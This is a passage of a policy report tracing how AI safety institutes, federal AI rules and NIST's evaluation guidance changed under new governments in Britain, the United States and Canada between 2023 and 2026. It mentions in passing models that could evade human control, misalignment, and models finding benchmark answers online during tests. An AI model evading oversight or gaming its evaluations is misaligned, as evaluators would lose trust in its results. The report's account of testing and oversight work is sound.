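A prime minister could announce the institute's closure at any time. Burnham abolished DSIT, a department with a research budget in the billions, within a day of taking office. A government that wanted to draw less attention could instead replace the directors, forbid publication or end pre-release testing. It could also cut another subject from the remit by letter, as Kyle did with bias.

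Some effects would take longer. Officials would have to consult staff before making them redundant, and the institute's grants to outside researchers are probably under contract for months or years. Inspect would remain in use because it is open source and other organisations could maintain it.

The bill Labour promised would have done little to stop a government with a majority from closing the institute, but it would have mattered for the institute's access to models. In September 2026 the companies could agree to the White House's request without breaking any British law. For those 17 days, the institute still had its name, staff and budget but could not count on seeing new American models before their release.

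## The United States: what the revocation of January 2025 removed and what it left

Much of the federal work on AI safety in 2024 stemmed from Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation ended companies' duty to report large training runs. Most of the other work survived in altered form, usually because it did not depend solely on the order.

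### What the Biden administration built

Biden's order gave NIST 270 days to produce documents including a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, a companion to NIST's guide on secure software, and guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws (Federal Register, 2023). NIST published on the last permitted day, 26 July 2024. Akin's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) lists three finished documents, a draft guide on the misuse of powerful models, and Dioptra, a free program for testing how well AI software withstands attacks.

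One of the finished documents was the Generative AI Profile, known as NIST AI 600-1. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests about 200 actions, sorted by the subcategories of the AI RMF. The risks include environmental impacts, harmful bias, "information integrity" (which covers misinformation) and "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated but false output. A hospital planning a chatbot for patients could look up confabulation, find the advice to verify the sources a model cites, and add this check to its testing plan. Like the AI RMF, the profile is voluntary.

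Biden made reporting mandatory under the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The requirement applied to models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or evade human control. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the order used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft and what their red-teaming had found.

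Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would reach the main threshold for models in about eleven and a half days. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when the government changed.

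The order did not mention an AI safety institute. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, set one up inside NIST in November 2023 to do much of the work the order assigned to her department. In February 2024 Elizabeth Kelly became its director, and NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to support it. That August the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

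The White House Office of Management and Budget wrote the rules for the government's own AI. It issued a memorandum in March 2024 on how agencies may use AI and another that autumn on how they should buy it.

### What fell and what stayed

Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's AI order, according to the notes to the U.S. Code on CustomsMobile. Biden's order was 59th on a list of 78 presidential actions that Trump cancelled together.

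Revoking an order does not cancel what agencies have already done under it, so Trump issued Executive Order 14179 three days after the revocation (Federal Register, 2025). He told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with a new policy of "global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those items, as far as the law allowed. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda. Anything the reviewers did not identify could continue.

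| Item | What it rested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | The order, using powers in the Defense Production Act | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Rules on federal use of AI | A budget office memorandum, the order and two statutes | Replaced in April 2025 |
| Rules on federal purchase of AI | A budget office memorandum | Replaced in April 2025 |
| Chief AI officers in agencies | The order and the memorandum on use | Kept, with a new emphasis |
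| Generative AI Profile | A NIST publication | Still on NIST's website in June 2026 |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' consent | Not affected by the revocation |
| AI Safety Institute | A decision by the commerce secretary | Converted in June 2025 |
| Consortium | Agreements with each member | New terms in March 2025, later a new name |
| AI RMF | The 2020 statute | Still version 1.0, under revision |

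The reporting duty ended immediately because the Defense Production Act permitted it but did not require it. The institute's legal basis was no firmer, yet it survived. A weak legal basis made both easy to remove, but the new government still had to want to remove them.

### The two memoranda on federal use, clause by clause

The budget office published both replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days after its deadline. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the new memoranda rescinded and replaced the two Biden memoranda.

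*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025) replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Shalanda Young, 2024) on federal use of AI. Both exempt national security systems and impose extra duties on agencies when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for an important decision.

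| Subject | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered uses | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Harms that count | Include harm to climate and the environment | Climate and the environment left out |
| Testing before use | Required, in conditions close to real use | Required, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data and risks, especially to underserved communities | Purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights |
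| Independent review | Required | Required, as part of the assessment |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review at least once a year | Continuous, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Discrimination | Test for significant gaps between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | Assess and monitor for unlawful discrimination |
| Notice to people affected | Required after an adverse decision | Not required |
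| Choosing a human instead | Required where practicable | Not required |
| Appeal to a human | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to submit feedback |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Waivers | Allowed if compliance would raise overall risk or block critical operations | The same test, in nearly the same words |
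| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Failure to comply | Stop using the AI | Stop using the AI |

The 2024 memorandum had fifteen minimum practices, six of them only for rights-impacting AI. Its successor has seven, but the cut is smaller than those counts suggest because the new text merges several of the old practices. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* concluded that the new guidance on high-impact AI and chief AI officers shares "the same DNA" as Biden's. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the IAPP that the new guidance refined what was already in place, so agencies did not need to throw out their earlier work.

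The losses fall mostly on people subject to agency decisions. Suppose a housing agency uses a model to screen public housing applications. Under the 2024 rules, it had to check whether the model was less accurate for some demographic groups, notify applicants when the model led to a refusal, and offer a human alternative where practicable. Under the 2025 rules, it must still test the model, assess its effects on civil rights, and allow appeals when appropriate. But it does not have to tell applicants that a model was involved, and people who don't know this are less likely to appeal.

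The new memorandum also gave agencies another year to comply, although the old deadline had passed seven weeks before Trump took office. An agency that had missed the old deadline could therefore keep running a high-risk system until April 2026 without having to show that it followed the minimum practices.

Older law explains part of the continuity, because some of the Biden rules that Trump's budget office kept originated in Trump's first term. Both memoranda cite the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed, and because of that act both require agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. The 2025 text also cites the act in its commitment to reduce unlawful discrimination. Both memoranda draw on Executive Order 13960, Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government.

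Biden's order required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and that requirement survived the order's revocation because the 2025 memorandum directed every agency to keep or name one. A fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, recast the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They lost their duty to promote equity and inclusion in how agencies govern AI, but they still oversee risk management and decide on waivers.

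Young had encouraged agencies to use the AI RMF for risks that the minimum practices did not cover, but the main text of the 2025 memorandum does not mention it. Young had also advised buyers to consider the carbon emissions of suppliers' data centres. The new memorandum omits this advice and directs agencies to buy American AI wherever they can.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on the AI RMF and was NIST's most experienced official on AI risk, also left NIST that year. Both departures came months before anyone announced a new mission. Press reports in February said that NIST was about to dismiss around 500 recent hires, but it dismissed far fewer in March.

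In early March, NIST sent consortium members a revised research agreement. In it, according to Wired, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, removed work on labelling AI-generated content, and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Members could still work with NIST, but on different problems. NIST later renamed the consortium.

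On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mission also changed.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science, practice and adoption of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
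| Testing | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Foreign models | Not a stated priority | Assess rivals' models, including for hidden backdoors |
| Work abroad | Build cooperation among safety institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |

Lutnick presented the conversion as a break with the past and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Both men had reason to describe it as they did, and Carson's group wanted the work to continue.

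The table supports Carson on testing, because CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the work on the most dangerous capabilities, which were also the core of the old institute's tests. It supports Lutnick on scope, because the mission no longer includes individual rights. MeriTalk reported in 2026 that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had also said the two bodies had "many of the same functions".

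Britain's Labour government had removed bias from its own institute's remit less than four months earlier, so a change of party in the White House cannot fully explain the narrower scope. Both governments kept the work on weapons and cyberattacks.

The American centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. By October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

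### The order to rewrite the AI RMF

Trump's revocation did not affect the AI RMF, because the framework is based on the 2020 statute and is older than Biden's order. The instruction to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change came from the AI Action Plan, which Trump had commissioned in his January order and the White House published on 23 July 2025.

There is less to remove than this suggests. The table counts the relevant passages in two parts of version 1.0, the executive summary (which NIST reproduces on its website) and the Core, whose categories and subcategories total 91 statements.

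| Subject | Executive summary | Core (91 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | None | None |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Not named, but three sentences on equitable or inequitable outcomes | Named in one statement, and two more ask for diverse teams |
| Climate change | Not named, but five sentences on the environment or sustainability | Not named, but one statement on environmental impact and one that mentions the planet |

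Read literally, the instruction affects one of the 91 statements in the Core, the category Govern 3, which gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. Read broadly, it affects five statements in the Core and eight sentences of the summary. An editor looking for single words might also remove a ninth sentence, on "inclusive economic growth". The rest of the framework, which explains risk and trustworthiness at greater length, also has some passages on equity and the environment.

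The Generative AI Profile contains far more of what the plan objects to. Its twelve risks include environmental impacts, harmful bias and misinformation, which it lists under another name. But the instruction concerned the AI RMF, and NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the profile in June 2026 with no notice that it was under revision.

That page stated that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August 2026 NIST's online resource centre still described the revision as in progress. NIST updated its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) on 30 September 2026 to use the new term, but the page still listed the framework under its old name. None of these pages offers a revised text.

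Some websites claim that NIST has released version 2.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* describes new material on attacks against AI systems, the security of model supply chains and incident response. NIST's own pages contradict this. I.S. Partners, a compliance firm, also writes that NIST has not formally released version 2.0, but suggests that newer profiles and guides effectively amount to an update. A company following the current framework should still use the January 2023 text.

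By August 2026 the revision had taken NIST more than a year. The agency wrote all of version 1.0 in 18 months, with help from more than 240 organisations, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page in its resource centre. Deleting a few passages should take much less time. NIST has not explained the delay. It may be planning a larger rewrite, or it may have few people to spare after the departures of 2025.

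NIST has acted faster on other parts of the Action Plan. In May 2026, more than 400 people took part in its workshop on handling AI incidents, such as attacks on AI systems or harm from a system's unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announced the workshop's report and cited the plan as the reason for the work.

NIST has also kept building on the framework it was told to revise. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a new AI RMF profile to help operators of critical infrastructure manage AI risks. The note's title still includes "Trustworthy AI". NIST would be unlikely to start a new profile if it expected to abandon the framework's basic structure, so the four functions will probably remain.

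### The case for the revision and the case against it

The administration bases its argument on free speech. Trump's January 2025 order stated that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and the Action Plan placed the instruction to NIST in a section on free speech and American values. On this view, a government that advises companies to treat misinformation as a risk also encourages them to suppress lawful opinions, because someone has to decide what is false. A voluntary guide can have this effect if companies adopt it to please regulators or win contracts.

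The administration also argues that NIST should do what it does best. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in 2026 that the agency and its AI centre should focus on standards, MeriTalk reported. By this reasoning, a goal for the make-up of a company's workforce is social policy and does not belong in a document about measuring AI risks.

Critics reply that some of these subjects are measurable risks. A model that makes more mistakes about one group than another has a technical fault, whatever one thinks of diversity policies. A researcher who worked with the AI Safety Institute, speaking anonymously to Wired about the new consortium terms, feared that discriminatory algorithms would go unchecked if the government ignored such problems.

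Critics defend the passages on diverse teams on practical grounds too. In the earlier example of a bank's loan model, the staff had to notice that the data included few recent immigrants before they could test for the problem. A team with varied backgrounds may be more likely to notice this. The other objection, about independence, is that companies trust NIST because its advice reflects evidence and open consultation, and that they may trust it less if the White House chooses which subjects it can mention.

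The two sides disagree less about measuring bias than the argument suggests. The instruction does not cover fairness or harmful bias, which the framework must address by statute, and the bank would still compare how often its model wrongly refuses different groups of customers. The two sides disagree more sharply about misinformation. NIST's profile treats it as a risk, while the administration sees the category as a threat to free speech. The Core does not include misinformation, so this dispute matters much more for the profile than for the framework the White House ordered NIST to change.

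## NIST's evaluation guidance, 2024 to 2026

NIST has not finished revising the AI RMF, but it has kept writing guidance on how to test AI models. This work began under Biden with a guide to managing misuse and has moved on under Trump to benchmarks, statistics and experiments with human participants. Most of the guidance is still in draft.

| Document | Issued | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
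| AI 800-1 | July 2024, January 2025 | Managing the risk that people misuse powerful models | Second draft; comments closed March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | January 2026 | Running automated benchmark tests | First draft; comments closed March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | February 2026 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published |
| AI 200-2 | August 2026 | Designing an assessment for a particular AI system | First draft; comments closed October 2026 |
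| SP 2400-102 | November 2026 | Classifying attacks on AI systems | Draft; comments open to 18 December 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | November 2026 | Measuring how much AI helps people do a task | First draft; comments open to 22 February 2027 |

### AI 800-1: managing misuse

The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), was for companies that build "dual-use foundation models", the Biden order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The draft covered only deliberate misuse, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception, and sexual images of children or of real people who had not consented. According to MeriTalk, Conrad Stosz, the institute's policy director, told a webinar that the guide dealt with both speculative national security risks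 and current harms.

The institute set seven objectives, and under each it listed practices for developers and documents they could share as evidence. Suppose a company plans a model that may be good at finding software flaws. Under the first two objectives, it would:

1. Write a threat profile that names a capability, an actor and a malicious task, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks.
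2. Estimate the damage, how often gangs might try, and how much the model would help them compared with the tools they already have.
3. Predict the model's abilities before training by comparing it with similar models, and record how uncertain the prediction is.
4. Decide what level of risk is unacceptable, weighing it against the model's benefits.
5. Plan security and safeguards, and plan to change course if the risk grows faster than they do.

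The remaining objectives covered theft of the model, measurement, the decision to release, monitoring after release, and disclosure. The institute let each company decide how much risk was acceptable, as NIST had in the AI RMF. But it suggested that companies share the level they chose, so outsiders could compare a model's test results with the company's limit.

The Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit backed by AI companies, praised the draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also welcomed it. However, its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) noted that accidents and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, still needed their own guidance.

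The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out in the last days of Biden's term. It gave the name "marginal risk" to the extra risk a model adds to what people can already do. After comments on the first draft, NIST added advice for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores. New appendices covered measurement, cyber misuse, and chemical and biological misuse, the last in 16 pages.

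The institute had already cut some topics in its second draft, before the change of government. It left deception out of the opening list of examples, though a footnote defining the models still mentioned it. It also removed bias, discrimination and hallucination, which the first draft had named as important risks outside the guide's scope. Readers who compare only the Biden and Trump documents could wrongly attribute these cuts to the new government.

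The institute last updated its *Guidelines* page (2024) on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, and invited comments on the draft until 15 March, so the new administration took over during the comment period. In March 2026, NIST still listed both versions as current drafts. This is weak evidence that anyone was working on them, because the list also includes drafts from 2019, and the second version had long since replaced the first.

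When Trump revoked Biden's order, the guide lost one of its legal bases and the official definition of the models it covered. But the institute had also cited the 2020 statute, which is still in force. NIST could have written a new definition and continued the work, so a lack of legal authority probably does not explain why the guide has stalled.

### AI 800-2: running a benchmark test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The US centre, then called CAISI, released its draft on benchmarks on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing a test, running it and reporting the result.

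Suppose an insurer wants to know which of two models is better at answering employees' questions about its policies. The insurer first writes down what it wants to measure and what decision depends on the result, then looks for a benchmark that measures that ability or a closely related one. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) explains that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with stable answers that software can check. They would work for "Does this policy cover flood damage?" but not for judging how kindly a model writes to a bereaved customer.

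Next the insurer designs the protocol, which is the full set of procedures for the test. The US centre proposed four principles for this:

- **Comparability:** the results should allow a fair comparison between models.
- **External validity:** the test should resemble real use.
- **Cost control:** the insurer should take account of the cost, since a model that spends longer reasoning may score higher but cost more to run.
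- **Performance optimisation:** where the aim is to find out what a model can do, the insurer should adjust prompts and tools to get its best work.

These principles can conflict. If the insurer gives both models the same prompt, the comparison looks fair, but the prompt may happen to suit one of them. Internet access is also a difficult choice, because employees would use the model with a search engine, but during a test the model might find the benchmark's answers online.

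After running the test and checking the software for bugs, the insurer reports the scores with standard errors or confidence intervals to show how much they could vary by chance. It describes the test in enough detail for others to judge it, and considers publishing results for each question as well as the average. The draft treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. The insurer can claim that one model answered more of these questions correctly under these conditions, but not that the model understands insurance.

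In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University approved of this structure but argued that it focused too much on accuracy. Drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models, they found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy had risen steadily.

Two models that each score 70% can differ in how predictably they fail. One may always fail on the same 30% of tasks, which its user can then give to a person, while the other may fail on different tasks each time, so its user can't know when to step in. The Princeton researchers ran every task five times to detect this difference, and they wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

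### AI 800-3: two meanings of accuracy

Part of the answer to this criticism was already in NIST's AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026). The report distinguishes between two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions the test could have included.

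A hypothetical 100-question benchmark shows why this matters. A model always gets 60 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right, so its true accuracy on the benchmark is 70%. The table gives the 95% margin of error around a measured score.

| | One attempt per question | Five attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±4.4 points | ±2.0 points |
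| Generalised accuracy | ±9.0 points | ±8.1 points |

The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from the 20 questions that the model answers inconsistently, and more attempts reduce it quickly. Generalised accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark's questions may be unusually easy or hard. More attempts at the same questions barely reduce that uncertainty, so the evaluator needs more questions. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark without good evidence that it is better at that kind of task.

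Keller and colleagues also recommend a method called a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, with *p* as the chance of a correct answer, it can be written:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The method requires more assumptions than a simple average but often gives narrower margins of error. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the work, describes a trial on 22 models and three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about reading simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies, but their answers to each question were more consistent in the first set. This is close to the distinction the Princeton researchers wanted evaluators to report.

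The method can also expose weaknesses in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for the models.

### SP 2400-801: measuring uplift

A benchmark tests a model alone, but misuse and ordinary work involve a person using the model. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) defines the baseline as a "status quo", such as an internet search. The US centre, by then called CAISSI, made this the subject of SP 2400-801, which it released for comment with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November.

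In a hypothetical study using this method, researchers want to know whether a model could help people without scientific training carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. Letting people try the procedure would be unsafe, so the researchers choose a harmless one that needs similar skills. They recruit 200 people and randomly assign half to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and the model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled. Graders who do not know who had the model then decide which participants' plans would work.

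In the internet-only group, 28 people succeed. In the group with the model, 42 do. The estimated uplift is the difference, 14 percentage points. Its standard error is:

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 100) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 1 to 27 points. The model probably helped, but the study can't show whether it helped a little or a lot. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 21 points.

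Small studies can also make a model look safer than it is. If only 36 people with the model had succeeded, the uplift would have been 8 points, with an interval from −5 to 21. A company might then report that it found no statistically significant uplift, which would be true, but the data would also fit an uplift of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 28% to 38%, the researchers would need about 340 people in each group. Recruiting that many people makes uplift studies much slower and more expensive than benchmarks, and developers may release a new model before the study of the old one is finished.

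The result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. If they can use last year's model, the measured uplift of the new one will probably be smaller, even though the new model helps just as much in total. That comparison suits a decision about releasing one more model, but it could hide a large increase in risk over several releases. A useful report states which tools each group had, which version of the model the researchers tested, whether its safeguards were on, how long participants had and how many dropped out.

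### What changed between the two administrations

| | AI 800-1, under Biden | AI 800-2 and SP 2400-801, under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Organised around | Managing a kind of harm | Carrying out a kind of test |
| Name for the technology | "Dual-use foundation models" | "Language models" in January 2026, "SI" in November |
| Comparison with people's other resources | One step in assessing each threat | The whole subject of SP 2400-801 |
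| Limit on acceptable risk | Each developer should set one | Outside the three parts of AI 800-2 |
| Numbering | AI 800 series | AI 800 series, then Special Publication 2400 series |

The idea that has most clearly lasted in the guidance is comparing a model with other resources. It has survived a change of president and two changes in the office's name. In July 2024 the institute asked developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker beyond existing tools. Six months later it called this "marginal risk", and by November 2026 its successor had devoted a separate guide to measuring uplift. The comparison may appeal to governments with different priorities because the same experiment can measure how much a model helps a nurse or an engineer.

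The switch to the term "super intelligence" (SI) in autumn 2026 looks mostly superficial. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems, uses "SI systems" in its summary but still lists "artificial intelligence" among its keywords.

The new numbering could mean that NIST no longer plans to finish the misuse guide, AI 800-1, or it could be a coincidence. NIST published earlier editions of the classification as AI 100-2, and the new one is SP 2400-102. If NIST renumbered the whole series this way, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801, but NIST has given that number to the uplift guide.

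This history seems to suggest that measurement methods are easier to keep than lists of harms. A new government can accept a formula for a margin of error without accepting its predecessor's views about which risks matter. Under Trump, NIST has issued four documents on how to test AI systems, while its guide to misuse has stalled. One of them, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage process for designing an assessment and presents it as a response to the AI RMF's call for testing.

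However, disagreement over the list of harms is unlikely to be the main reason the misuse guide stalled. NIST has continued to update its classification of attacks, which is also a list of things that can go wrong. According to NIST (2026), the new edition focuses on attacks on AI agents, which are systems that take actions with little supervision. The stalled guide is also mostly about weapons and cyberattacks, which the Trump administration made priorities for the US centre.

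A better explanation for the delay of the misuse guide, AI 800-1, may be that the institute wanted developers to decide in advance how much risk was too much, and to change their plans if a model exceeded that limit. The US centre's AI 800-2 advises evaluators only on how to get sound results. A company could follow all of that advice, find that its model is very good at breaking into networks, and release it anyway. Advice on holding back a model is harder to reconcile with a policy of global AI dominance than advice on how to evaluate one. Still, this is one change of government in one country, and the staff departures of 2025 could also have delayed AI 800-1.

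### Who uses the guidance

These documents are voluntary, so they matter only if people choose to follow them. The best evidence of use comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. In July 2026 the network published advice for independent evaluators that builds on AI 800-2 and borrows three of its four design principles. AI 800-2 was still a draft at the time, which suggests that evaluators can find a text useful before NIST finishes it. But the United States belongs to the network, so this is not a fully independent endorsement.

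In July 2026 NIST opened a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that only the programme holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them and models from looking up the answers. The advice on internet access in AI 800-2 is based on the same concern.

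Outsiders can now see less of how the guidance develops. In 2025 people could comment on AI 800-1 through regulations.gov, the government's public comment website. For AI 800-2, the US centre took comments by email and did not plan to publish them. If the final version drops a recommendation, readers may not be able to tell whether companies objected to it.

There is little evidence yet that AI companies follow the guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's praise in 2024 shows that its members found the first draft of AI 800-1 acceptable, but not that they changed how they test. Researchers could track use of the Cybersecurity Framework by counting mentions of it in annual reports, and the closest equivalent here would be system cards. A company that followed AI 800-2 would publish the number of attempts at each question and a margin of error for each score, whether or not it mentioned NIST. But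 a company that published these figures might have taken the practice from academic research, where repeated trials and confidence intervals were standard long before NIST recommended them for AI.

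## Canada, South Korea, Japan and Australia: bills, laws and institutes under new leaders

Britain and the United States changed governing party soon after founding their testing bodies. Of Canada, South Korea, Japan and Australia, only South Korea did. Canada and Japan changed leader within the same party. Australia kept its prime minister and governing party, but a new minister took charge of AI.

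| Country | Who left and who took over | Governing party |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney, March 2025 | Liberal throughout |
| South Korea | Yoon Suk Yeol to Lee Jae-myung, June 2025 | People Power Party, then Democratic Party |
| Japan | Fumio Kishida to Shigeru Ishiba, October 2024; Ishiba to Sanae Takaichi, October 2025 | Liberal Democratic Party throughout, with a new partner from October 2025 |
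| Australia | Industry minister Ed Husic to Tim Ayres, May 2025 | Labor throughout |

### Canada: the bill lapsed and the institute stayed

Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as one of three acts in Bill C-27. According to the law firm Blakes, anyone responsible for an AI system would have had to decide whether it was "high-impact" and, if so, identify, assess, reduce and monitor its risks. The AI RMF recommends much the same steps, but AIDA would have made them compulsory. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have helped the minister enforce them. The act would also have made it an offence to supply a system likely to cause serious harm.

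The bill did not define "high-impact", which caused problems in committee. In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent members the full text of a long set of amendments that dealt with high-impact systems, added duties for general-purpose systems and strengthened the commissioner's role.

The House of Commons approved C-27, the bill containing AIDA, in principle in April 2023 by votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112 (Parliament of Canada, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, 2022). The industry committee then held 34 meetings on the bill between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024, but never sent it back to the House.

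On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced his resignation, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request, ending the session. All pending bills die on prorogation, according to Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025). To become law, they have to be reintroduced and pass three readings in each chamber. The committee had not met on C-27 for more than three months by the time of prorogation, which may only have ended a bill that was already stalled.

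Carney took office on 14 March and called an election nine days later. The Liberals, who had written AIDA, won on 28 April and could have revived it. Instead, Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that the government would put less weight on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. In June 2026, the Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which promises new laws on privacy and online safety, but its chapter on protecting Canadians includes no successor to AIDA.

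Canada's online safety bill is now its main route to binding rules on AI, similar to the cybersecurity bill in Britain. The government introduced it as Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, reports that it would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill a good first step whose effect would depend on the details.

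C-34's scope is much narrower than AIDA's. AIDA was meant to cover systems such as a bank's model for screening loans, which would probably fall outside a bill about social media and chatbots. C-34 also faces the same risk as its predecessor. In July 2026 it was still waiting for its second reading debate, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-34, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026).

Officials launched Canada's voluntary code for generative AI in 2023 as a stopgap until AIDA became law. The code has outlasted the bill, but it had 46 signatories in March 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), and still had 46 in June 2026. The government did release a guide to help smaller firms apply the code.

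Rules for the government's own use of AI also continued. *What's Next After AIDA?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, points out that instruments issued by the Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, did not depend on the bill. Ontario was making rules of its own.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, an acronym the US centre also used for a time) opened on 12 November 2024, eight weeks before AIDA lapsed. It was not established by statute. Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives its budget as C$50 million over five years and places it in the federal industry department. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the UK institute's budget. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that more than half of the money, C$27 million, goes to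 the research organisation CIFAR. CIFAR funds outside researchers, while the National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses.

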